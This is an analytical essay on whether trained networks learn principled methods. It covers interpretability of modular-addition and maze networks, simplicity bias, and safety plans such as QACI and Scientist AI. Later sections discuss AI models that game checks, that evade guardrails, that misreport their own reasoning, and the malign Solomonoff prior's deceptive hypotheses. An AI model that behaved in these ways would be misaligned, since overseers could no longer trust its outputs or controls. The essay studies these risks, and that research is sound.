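In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. The school method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's method from 1969 needs 7 instead of 8 for 2-by-2 tables, so using it twice handles 4-by-4 tables with 49. For complex numbers, nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years with a scheme that can be reused on the blocks of larger tables.

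AlphaEvolve found the scheme without deriving it. It improved a program that adjusts the coefficients of the 48 products in small steps to reduce the error, much as training does, and then rounds them to exact values. Anyone can prove the result correct by multiplying out the products and comparing all 16 entries, but this short proof doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that needs only rational numbers. They got it by applying a symmetry transformation to AlphaEvolve's scheme, so they showed that the complex numbers were inessential but didn't derive the number 48 independently. Strassen's own scheme also looked arbitrary when he published it in 1969, and mathematicians have since found several ways to explain it. In 2017, Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore gave a short derivation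 based on the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. The lack of an explanation for AlphaEvolve's scheme after little more than a year is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 vary in how much they explain. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the *Jacobian conjecture*, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture is about mappings that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a mapping stretches or shrinks space near each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the conjecture implies that no two points end up in the same place. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample in three dimensions that is short enough for one social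 media post. Its determinant is always −2, but it sends several points to the same place. Routine algebra is enough to check that the formula works, but again the check doesn't show why anyone should have expected such a formula to exist.

*Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (Jin, 2026) refutes a conjecture that certain polynomials can always be decomposed into a small quantity of simpler pieces. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the core idea, a dual argument, which assigns every polynomial a value so that the pieces all have small values and the polynomial being decomposed has a very large one. Any decomposition must then use a huge quantity of pieces, just as you can't assemble a thousand pounds' worth of goods from a few items worth a pound each. This explains why the conjecture fails, and it covers every possible decomposition at once. But Jin reorganised the proof to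 make it clearer, so some of what makes it explanatory may be his own work.

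## Is there a principled procedure inside what training finds?

The commenter who replied to quila may be right that training and principled methods do not differ in kind. This claim is easier to assess if we separate the process that adjusts a network from the program the trained network runs.

Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes machine learning as searching over computer programs instead of writing one. In deep learning, every setting of a network's adjustable numbers, or *weights*, is a candidate program.

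Sometimes a formula gives the same result as training. Cotra notes that fitting a straight line to data needs no search in the usual sense. For the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), the line with the smallest squared error is y = 2.5x − 1. School algebra gives this line directly, and training would gradually approach the same slope and intercept from any starting point. The commenter is right about this case, but nobody has a formula for the weights of a large network.

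The program that training finds could be almost anything, including a table of memorised answers, a set of rules of thumb, or a method that a mathematician could prove correct. The commenter's view will look right if people who reverse-engineer networks keep finding methods they can state and justify, and if a theory comes to predict which method training will find. quila's fear will look better founded if these people instead find thousands of unrelated tricks that differ between training runs, and can't tell where the tricks will fail.

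### Addition on a clock face

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. This means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, much as a clock does with 12. The researchers trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but most of the others wrong, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*.

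The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Write w for 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. To add a and b, the network does the following:

- It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
- It combines these using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for sines.
- It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and lower if it is wrong.
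- It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, for example, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Because 113 is prime, each wave peaks only at the right answer, so no wrong answer can score 5.

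There is strong evidence that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, its performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Replacing the network's final scores with the best-fitting sum of these cosines cut the error on new sums to about a fifth. The rotation method had been developing gradually before the sudden improvement, which came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

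Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network, yet the method provably works. People can also derive suitable weights without training, as *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) does for an even simpler network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the weights are set to cosines given by a formula, the chance of a correct sum approaches 1 as the network gets wider. So training and a principled derivation can arrive at the same solution for modular addition. But researchers published these derivations after seeing networks learn the task, so training may have helped them know what to look for.

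### How many methods did the networks learn?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* how other researchers later found a second method, which they named the *pizza* in contrast to the first, the *clock*. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in a direction halfway between them, which helps to reveal the sum but is little use when the points are nearly opposite. Which method a network learns depends on details of its design and training, and one network can contain both.

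McCracken and colleagues argue that these are versions of a single method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that you can identify a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in the network picks out a set of possible answers that includes the right one, and only the right answer is in every set. The sets are approximate because the frequencies usually don't divide the modulus exactly.

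They also prove that a few frequencies are enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least an even chance of separating the right answer modulo 113 from every wrong one by a modest margin, and twelve have the same chance modulo a million. They trained networks with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies used grew with the modulus about as slowly as the formula implies, except in the simplest networks, which used nearly all of them.

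This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but how much it shows depends on how loosely one describes a method. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two programs that both run breadth-first search but store their lists differently. The comparison seems fair, although one can predict less about each network from a description loose enough to cover them all.

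Some of what training finds here depends on luck. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the choice of frequencies as a kind of lottery, in which those favored by the random initial weights tend to win. So there may be no reason why the network uses frequencies 14 and 35 rather than 15 and 36, though there is a reason why it uses waves. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a network with only one neuron need not produce a single clean frequency.

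One method is also easy to mistake for another. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formulas for the clock accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in artificial data from a pure pizza network, so a good fit does not by itself identify the method. Removing parts of the network, as Nanda and colleagues did, is stronger evidence because it tests whether the network uses those parts.

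### Filling in dead ends

Networks have also learned to solve mazes, quila's own example. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained a network on pictures of mazes, 9 pixels by 9. The network applies the same block of layers in repeated rounds and receives the maze again as input in each one. It ran for at most 30 rounds in training, but with more rounds it solved 97 per cent of 59-by-59 mazes and 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201. Its solutions to another 20 of those 100 each had one wrong pixel.

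This suggests that the network had learned a procedure it could keep applying, rather than memorized routes. In another test, Bansal and colleagues let a network work on one maze for 50 rounds, then replaced its internal numbers with those it had produced for a different maze. The network recovered and solved the original maze.

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, identified a likely procedure, *dead-end filling*. It blocks every dead end except the start and the exit, then any new dead ends that result, until none remain. In the nine-cell maze described earlier, it blocks C and H first, then G, then D, leaving A, B, E, F and I, which form the route.

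The method is principled in both senses, because it is quick and we can show in advance that it works. A route needs one way into a cell and another way out, so it never passes through a dead end. In a connected maze without loops, the filling continues until only the route remains. But if a passage is opened between E and H, the cells A, B, E, H, G and D form a loop. Only C is now a dead end, so the method leaves both ways round the loop unfilled.

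Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network's output was the same as that of dead-end filling 98.8 per cent of the time, including when dead-end filling was wrong. Knutson and colleagues also found a difference when they changed where the route began:

| Mazes | Dead-end filling | The network |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, starting at a dead end, up to 99 by 99 | Always right | Right on every maze tested, after 3,000 rounds |
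| With loops | Leaves the loops in | Usually leaves the loops in |
| No loops, 9 by 9, starting at a random position, which may or may not be a dead end | Always right | Right on 72 per cent |

All the training mazes started at a dead end, so the network may depend on this. Assuming that the network does dead-end filling correctly predicts that it will fail on mazes with loops, but gives the wrong prediction for the mazes in the last row. A match of 98.8 per cent on one collection of mazes was not enough to show that the network had learned dead-end filling.

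Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes that included some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but these networks were worse at extending what they had learned to larger mazes. The researchers could not match the new networks to any known algorithm. They suggest that the original network may have learned the simplest procedure that fitted its examples, which happened to be a good one.

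### Small networks and mazes with loops

In 2025, small networks of a similar kind attracted attention by beating much larger language models on puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million weights. It simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million. Both models learn from about a thousand puzzles of each kind and improve their answers over many rounds.

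Their maze test, Maze-Hard, has 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each 30 by 30. Solutions are at least 110 steps long, according to *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). TRM's published score was 85.3 per cent. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) report that their simpler version of TRM matches TRM on Maze-Hard with the same training data, number of weights and amount of computing.

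Scores on Maze-Hard partly measure how well a network predicts which of many equally short routes is labelled correct. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that a maze in the dataset can have between ten thousand and ten billion shortest routes. Only one is marked as correct, the one selected by the program that made the labels. On mazes with only one shortest route, very small networks reach about 99 per cent. The test mazes are also the same size as the training mazes, so a high score doesn't show that a network's method would work on larger ones.

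*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) shows more clearly how a trained model can handle loops. Its basic model works on mazes with a single route but solves none in Maze-Hard, because choosing a way round a loop requires knowing how far each cell is from the exit. With an extra layer that can store something like these distances, the model solves 99.9 per cent of the Maze-Hard mazes after less than 30 seconds of training. Its method resembles breadth-first search working backwards from the exit. But the designers already knew that the model needed to store distances, so training only had to supply the details.

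A network can fit its training examples without learning a general method. Glass and colleagues trained a simplified version of TRM that solved over 99 per cent of its training sudokus but at most 57.4 per cent of new ones. Their full model makes some of its internal numbers change slowly and reads its answers only from those. It did better than TRM on new sudokus, with the same number of weights.

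None of the procedures found in these maze networks is search-and-check. A LessWrong essay, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, predicts that networks will usually learn bundles of heuristics instead, because a trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each problem and considering many candidates uses a lot of it. The essay names randomised mazes as a possible exception because they offer few shortcuts. In these cases, training seems to have found methods that need less computation than search-and-check but are not loose heuristics.

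Large language models can instead search for an answer and check each attempt. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) studied models solving mazes from pictures. In their visible reasoning, the Claude models described the picture as a grid, then tried a path, hit a wall, went back and tried another, even though the instructions ruled out search programs. The written reasoning may not fully reflect what the network computes, but it shows that training can produce systems that search, in addition to systems that deduce.

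### Teaching grandmasters

Nobody knows a complete method for chess that is fast enough to use, so we have no such method to compare a trained network with. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn some of what its training had found.

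They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept only patterns that seemed rare in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Each pattern, or *concept*, came with a set of positions that illustrated it.

Four leading grandmasters took part. Each first tried some of the positions, then saw the moves AlphaZero would play in them, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

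This is suggestive, because the players could apply what they had learned to positions they had not seen. But the study was very small, with four players and a few positions each, and it had no comparison group that practised on unrelated positions. The players may also have learned to guess which moves AlphaZero would choose, since an answer counted as right if it agreed with AlphaZero. The researchers had left out anything that a weaker network couldn't learn, so the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters also saw moves without explanations, so they may have gained a better feel for certain positions without being able to give a reason for the moves.

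### Why would training find a good method?

A theory of training would have to explain why training so often finds programs that work on new examples when many others fit the old ones equally well. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues proposed that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions. They tested this on functions that take seven bits and output one bit. Seven bits have 128 settings, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If a network is trained on half the settings, 2^64 functions fit the data perfectly, and by the no-free-lunch argument the average such function does no better than chance on the rest.

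Mingard and colleagues estimated how often a network with random weights computes each function. Simple functions, which have patterns that a compression program can exploit, came up far more often than complicated ones. The researchers treated these frequencies as a prior and updated it on the training examples using Bayes' theorem. The result closely predicted which functions ordinary training would find.

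The strength of the preference for simple functions also matters. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones. If the prior for each function falls by about half with every extra bit of complexity, the two effects cancel, and each level of complexity gets about the same total prior. When Mingard and colleagues changed the networks' initial settings to weaken the preference, the trained networks still fitted the training examples but did worse on new ones.

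This is some of the best evidence for the commenter's view, because it suggests that training resembles a principled method, Bayesian updating with a prior somewhat like Solomonoff's. But the detailed prediction covers only a tiny problem. The preference also can't simply be for short programs, because ordinary training can't learn the parity of a long string, which a short program can compute.

Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than people think. Networks often have far more weights than examples and can even memorise random labels, which seems to conflict with older advice to keep models small. Wilson points out that much simpler models behave in the same way, and that long-standing theory covers both. What matters, he thinks, is a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. One version of the theory states that, with 95 per cent confidence,

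error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((L ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n),

where n is the number of examples and L is the length in bits of the trained network after compression, using a coding scheme fixed beforehand. With a million examples, a network that compresses to 100,000 bits can do at most about 19 percentage points worse on new examples than on old ones. If it compresses only to a million bits, the limit is 59 points, which is useless for most purposes. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula.

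The theorem applies after training, once someone can see how far the network compresses. It can justify trusting a result, but it doesn't explain why training arrives at a compressible network.

A preference for simplicity can also lead training to the wrong program. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use *singular learning theory*, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. In this theory, a group of similar solutions has a cost of roughly

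n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

where n is the number of examples and λ measures complexity. The group with the lower cost has the higher probability. Suppose one solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is lower by 5. The formula then favours the simpler, less accurate solution until there are about 4,200 examples. The result is about Bayesian learning, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training need not find the solutions that are most probable on this theory.

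Sterkenburg warns that finding a bias of this kind is only the start of an explanation. A researcher also needs to explain why the bias suits the problems people care about, since it would do badly in a world of complicated patterns. For example, the dead-end-filling network's preference for simple procedures worked well on mazes without loops and badly on mazes with them, although the network and its training were the same.

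Work from 2026 has not closed this gap. Ebtekar and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited computing time, so it leaves out how training finds anything. The accounts of modular addition follow training in detail, but only for one task and very small networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that this task is convenient because, in the right coordinates, adding a fixed number just rotates each wave. What looks like a large table of unrelated answers therefore has a simple structure that mathematicians already understood, and few other tasks are known to have anything comparable.

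### From small networks to large ones

The successes described so far therefore come from a biased sample. Researchers recognised the rotations because they knew trigonometry, and dead-end filling because it was already in the literature. If a network used a good method that nobody had thought of, researchers might have reported only that they couldn't find an algorithm, and they would probably have reported the same thing if it used no general method. Knutson and colleagues' retrained networks could be either kind.

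Large language models are a harder test. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined three models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They found that the models represented whole numbers as points on a kind of spiral, which combines several circles with a straight line, and added two numbers partly by rotating these points. Nobody had trained the models specifically to add, so the clock method also occurs outside the small networks built to study it.

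Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who also examined arithmetic in models of this size, described what they found as a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons responded to narrow patterns, such as a result that falls within a certain range, and the model reached the right answer because many of these neurons made it more likely at once. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns how a model represents numbers and the other how it uses them to produce an answer. But the same skill can look more or less principled depending on which of these is examined.

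Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in March 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of its network roughly estimated the answer while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. Both parts make sense, and the combination resembles the way overlapping sets pick out an answer in modular addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. So when a system explains how it got an answer, it may describe a correct procedure that it did not use.

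Anthropic's researchers said their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They worked with a simplified copy of the network, and even in the successful cases they explained only part of what it was doing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise expect many learned programs to be collections of partial methods and heuristics, less tidy than anything a programmer would write.

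The evidence from small networks is enough to reject the strong version of quila's fear, that whatever training finds must be a coincidence. There is much less evidence about large models. The parts that researchers have explained often make sense, but those were the easiest to explain, and nobody knows how much of the rest is like them.

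## What happens to plans that use an idealised intelligence as an oracle?

If nobody can tell how much of a large model consists of sound methods, one alternative is to define ideal reasoning mathematically and make an AI system conform to it. Several plans for safe AI do this, but they use the ideal in different ways. Some use it only to define a goal or a right answer, so a standard of correctness is enough. Others would have people build the ideal reasoner, run it and act on its answers, which requires the ideal to be a procedure.

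Solomonoff induction can do the first job and not the second. It has a precise definition, so it can appear inside another definition, but nobody can run it and ask it questions. The three plans below all accept this. Each uses an ideal to define something, and each also has a part that someone would have to build:

| Plan | What the ideal defines | What people would have to build |
|---|---|---|
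| Indirect normativity | What a person would conclude after unlimited reflection | An AI that acts on its best guesses about that conclusion |
| QACI | What a person would have answered to a different question | An AI that pursues any goal stated in mathematics |
| Scientist AI | The probability of each statement, given the data | A network whose answers come close to those probabilities |

### A goal that nobody can calculate

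*Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano (2012) expressed this idea mathematically in *A formalization of indirect normativity*.

The first stage of the definition takes a long record of what one person perceived and did, and uses a prior like Solomonoff's to weight every program that reproduces the record. The weighted programs serve as a mathematical stand-in for the person. The second stage places the stand-in in a simple imagined environment with an unlimited computer and as much time as it wants, where it can study ethics, simulate advisers and change its mind. Eventually it outputs a number that rates what the AI has done, and the AI's goal is to maximise that number.

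Nobody runs this process, so the AI has to guess its result, much as a person can bet sensibly on a digit of pi that is too hard to calculate. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the process would rate plan A at 0.7 and a 10 per cent chance that it would rate it at 0. It is sure that plan B would get 0.6. Plan A has an expected rating of 0.63, so the AI chooses A. Christiano said in a later discussion that he assumed it was infeasible to predict such long reflection exactly, and that the AI would act on its uncertainty instead.

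The definition therefore doesn't require an ideal procedure, but its stand-in depends on the choice of universal machine. The result may also depend on details of the imagined environment, such as which arguments the person meets first. Christiano has suggested that people may have conflicting preferences that develop differently depending on the path their reflection takes. The formula gives one answer for each set-up, but that doesn't make any of these answers right.

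One critic worried that the AI might influence the imagined person, who could use their unlimited computer to simulate it. The AI might then behave so as to persuade the person to give it an easy goal. The reply was that the AI can't influence someone who pays no attention to it. This seems right, but it means the person has to avoid simulating the AI while working out how to rate its actions.

Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, the formalisation was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI.

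### Replacing the question

Tamsin Leake's plan, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), defines a goal similarly but starts from a single question and answer. Leake explains the reasoning behind it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from an animated series.

A user stores a piece of data, the "question", on a computer. After a fixed time, perhaps a day, the user stores a second piece, the "answer". The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been something else, such as a request to choose between two goals for the AI. A user who needs more than a day can put notes and a further question into the answer, and the goal's definition can use these as the input to another imaginary interval. Chains of intervals resemble HCH, an imagined tree of people who pass questions to copies of the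 same arrangement.

A mathematical definition of this has to locate the question within a complete description of the world, replace it with a new one, work out what happens next, and locate the answer. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function called a carver, which separates one piece of data from the rest of a world and can put a different piece in its place. The carver isn't given the computer's location, so the definition considers many ways of carving up the world. According to the sketch, nearly all of them will return garbage when applied to other worlds. The hope is that the ones that work will outweigh the rest.

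Suppose ten of 1,000 equally weighted carvings work and return the user's true answer. If the other 990 return random strings of a million bits, almost certainly no two of them will agree, so the true answer wins with ten votes. But if fifty of the faulty carvings return a million zeros, that answer wins with fifty votes. The plan therefore depends on faulty carvings making different errors, but simple faulty rules often make the same one.

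In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson give a full mathematical statement of the goal and say they believe it has most of the critical details. Like Christiano's definition, the goal gives control to one person or group. If the user wanted only as many diamonds as possible, an AI that pursued the goal perfectly would make diamonds.

### Who pursues the goal?

Orthogonal, the research organisation where Leake developed QACI, divides its plan into a formal goal and an AI that takes any formal goal as input and returns actions that pursue it. The lack of an ideal procedure causes trouble for the second part, and Christiano's definition needs something similar to that part.

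Hutter's algorithm for all well-defined problems accepts formal specifications, but it would take far too long to run, and it helps only with problems that some program can be proven to solve. If engineers train the AI instead, they need to score each attempt, and nobody can calculate a score under QACI. They would have to train it on formal goals with results they can check, such as finding a short proof or a small circuit, and hope that it pursues the QACI goal in the same way.

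Two different programs could do equally well in that training. One pursues whatever goal someone states, and the other produces whatever will pass the check. They behave identically until someone gives them a goal with no check, such as QACI. Researchers could discover where the dead-end-filling network went wrong only because they could calculate the right routes. With QACI, they would have nothing to compare the AI's choices with.

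In reply, Orthogonal recommends doing research by starting from a story, even a remotely plausible one, in which the world avoids disaster from AI, and working backwards to what the story requires. This is a reasonable way to avoid working on parts that could never fit together, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the second part. The plan is also in a race with AI companies, because a definition of a good goal is little use if they have already trained powerful systems that can't take a goal in that form.

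### Training towards the posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) assume from the outset that engineers will have to train the oracle. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. It would help scientists and act as a *guardrail*, estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

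The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories and weights them by Bayes' theorem, with a prior like Solomonoff's. An *inference machine* then gives the probability of any answer to any question by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and an action is harmless according to one and deadly according to the other. An ordinary learner may settle on the first by accident. Ideal Bayesian averaging gives a 50 per cent chance of death, so the guardrail blocks the action.

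Exact averaging is infeasible, so both parts are neural networks that approximate it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding good moves takes a large trained network. Similarly, the formula for the *posterior*, the probabilities after updating on the data, determines what the oracle should answer, but the networks have to be trained to approximate those answers.

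Their main reply to worries about approximation is that their training objective has a single best solution, the right set of probabilities. More computing should therefore bring the network closer to the truth, while a system that learns from human approval may get better at deceiving people. They admit that convergence is guaranteed only in the limit. They compare finding good theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where someone who hasn't visited every spot can't be sure of having found every mountain. As a partial remedy, they would give the system all the theories that human scientists have already proposed.

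Limited computing also changes how much weight the system gives to different theories. Bengio and colleagues explain that the equations of quantum physics are simple and accurate, but a network can't use them to predict what a large molecule will do. In practice, the equations will therefore explain the data poorly, and the network will put more weight on the rougher rules of chemistry. Human scientists sensibly do the same, but it means that the practical system may rank theories quite differently from the ideal posterior.

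Competition is a serious problem for the guardrail. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a cleverer AI could find ways round it. Yet they report that the proposed training methods had worked only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. If the principled system falls behind, it can't serve as the guardrail. They argue that separating the theories from the inference should reduce the amount of real data needed, since a system that knows the rules can generate its own practice examples, as Go programs do. As a stopgap, they suggest fine-tuning an existing language model to act as the guardrail, but that brings back the imitation of human behaviour that the long-term plan is meant to avoid.

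*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer compares the estimates with thresholds set in advance. Other controls, at least partly independent of the predictor, add further checks. This would make the plan depend less on how close the network comes to the ideal.

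### What someone said and what is true

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version of the plan in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, Bengio's organisation for developing the plan. The paper addresses how a system trained mostly on human writing could learn to report what is true instead of what people write.

Its answer is to label the data. If a newspaper prints that a drug is safe, the training data records "this newspaper printed, on this date, that the drug is safe" instead of "the drug is safe". The longer statement is true whether or not the drug is safe. The system must then treat the drug's safety as a hidden fact that might help to explain the article. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that the drug is safe, and estimates that the newspaper would print the claim 90 per cent of the time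 if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. After reading the article, it should raise the probability that the drug is safe to 60 per cent. A program that only continued text in the newspaper's style would output that the drug is safe.

For most hidden facts, training never reveals the right answer. The system might learn to read "the drug is safe" as meaning that the drug is safe, or that well-informed people would say so. Both readings can fit the same articles, but they give different answers to the questions people would want an oracle to answer. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*.

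Bengio and colleagues give two replies. First, a hidden fact such as the drug's safety can explain hospital records, trial results and many separate articles at once, so it should explain the data more simply than a theory about what people say. Second, the system has to state in ordinary language the hidden facts it relies on, and these statements have to support its predictions during training, so a made-up rationale should make those predictions less accurate. Both replies are plausible, but Bengio and colleagues describe the claims about generalisation as premises that need empirical support. They also grant that eliciting latent knowledge remains partly unsolved, because a network might contain beliefs that it can't put into words. They specify what the labelling system must achieve but don't give a finished method for labelling.

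### A bound on dangerous predictors

The 2026 paper also contains a theorem about safety. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if people who used it behind its guardrail would face more than a certain level of risk. For any stage of training, it shows that, under stated conditions,

chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance on the training objective, with each predictor weighted by its probability before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion when C is 1,000, but may be as high as one in 1,000 when C is a billion.

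The argument that R is small concerns harms that need many coordinated mistakes. To help a long and dangerous plan succeed, the predictor has to underestimate the risk repeatedly, in ways that fit together. If there were 100 such questions and an independent 1 per cent chance of a mistake on each, the chance of getting all of them wrong would be 1 in 10^200. The argument that C is small is that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it doesn't favour predictors that bring about some outcome in the world.

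This is a good reason not to expect a network to arrive at an elaborate plot by chance, but the argument is weaker for errors with a common cause. A network that had learned one simple rule, such as "actions that look like routine maintenance are safe", could get all 100 questions wrong together. Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random weights are biased towards simple functions, so treating the errors as independent could make R look much too small. The theorem would still hold, because its definition of R allows for shared causes, but nobody has measured R or C for a realistic system.

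The theorem also uses the ideal posterior to measure danger. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information for that posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, or several predictors that interact.

### When accuracy is not enough

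Even an ideal posterior would not settle what an oracle should say about events that its own answer affects. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing this week, customers may withdraw their money, and the chance may become 90 per cent. If it announces 5 per cent, customers may leave their money in the bank, and the chance may be 5 per cent. Both forecasts would then be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give, even though customers would certainly prefer the 5 per cent forecast.

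In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the circle, but if the supposition contradicts information the system already has, its probability is zero. Bayes' theorem then leaves the answer undefined, as it did for the walker who found no exit, and no answer the system gave would be wrong. They therefore suggest rejecting questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. The 2026 version has the system model the release of each answer as an outside intervention, and a separate program with rules that people can inspect chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts.

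In 2016, Christiano raised a stranger problem with the prior. Solomonoff's mixture includes every program, and some short programs simulate universes with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in a few of these universes and work out that beings elsewhere use Solomonoff's mixture to make important decisions. They could then arrange for some easily described part of their own universe to show a copy of the data those other beings are receiving. The program that simulates their universe would then count as a hypothesis about that data. It would gain credibility by predicting correctly for years, then give a false prediction when doing so served its inhabitants' purposes.

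The outcome depends on how long these programs are compared with an honest one. An honest hypothesis about what a camera will record must describe the laws of physics and specify where in the universe the camera is and how to read it. To use invented numbers, the laws might take 500 bits and the camera 300. The simulated beings' universe might also take 500 bits. They can choose a place to display their predictions that takes only 100 bits to specify. They also need to imitate only cameras whose recordings inform important decisions, and picking those out might take another 50 bits. The hostile hypothesis is then 150 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^150 times the weight. With other numbers the honest hypothesis would be shorter, and nobody knows the real figures.

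The mixture is correct here by Solomonoff's standard, because it gives each program the weight that the formula requires. So even a perfect implementation of this ideal might be unsafe as an oracle. Plans that use the ideal only as a definition have the same problem. If the stand-in for Christiano's imagined person comes from a weighted mixture of programs, some of those programs might reproduce the person's recorded behaviour perfectly and then do something else in the new environment.

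Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, and that just 10 extra bits cut the theory's prior by a factor of 1,024. This works against an agenda that someone has added to an honest theory. It does not seem to answer Christiano's argument, in which the agents evolve from simple laws and their goals take no extra bits to describe.

Their second answer is stronger. A network with limited computing can't spare enough to simulate another universe and work out what its inhabitants would plan, just to forecast a camera's next image. A theory that requires this will therefore predict the data badly and lose weight. But this protection depends on the network falling short of the ideal, so it weakens as computing grows. That is in tension with their claim that more computing makes the Scientist AI safer. They say the threat needs more research.

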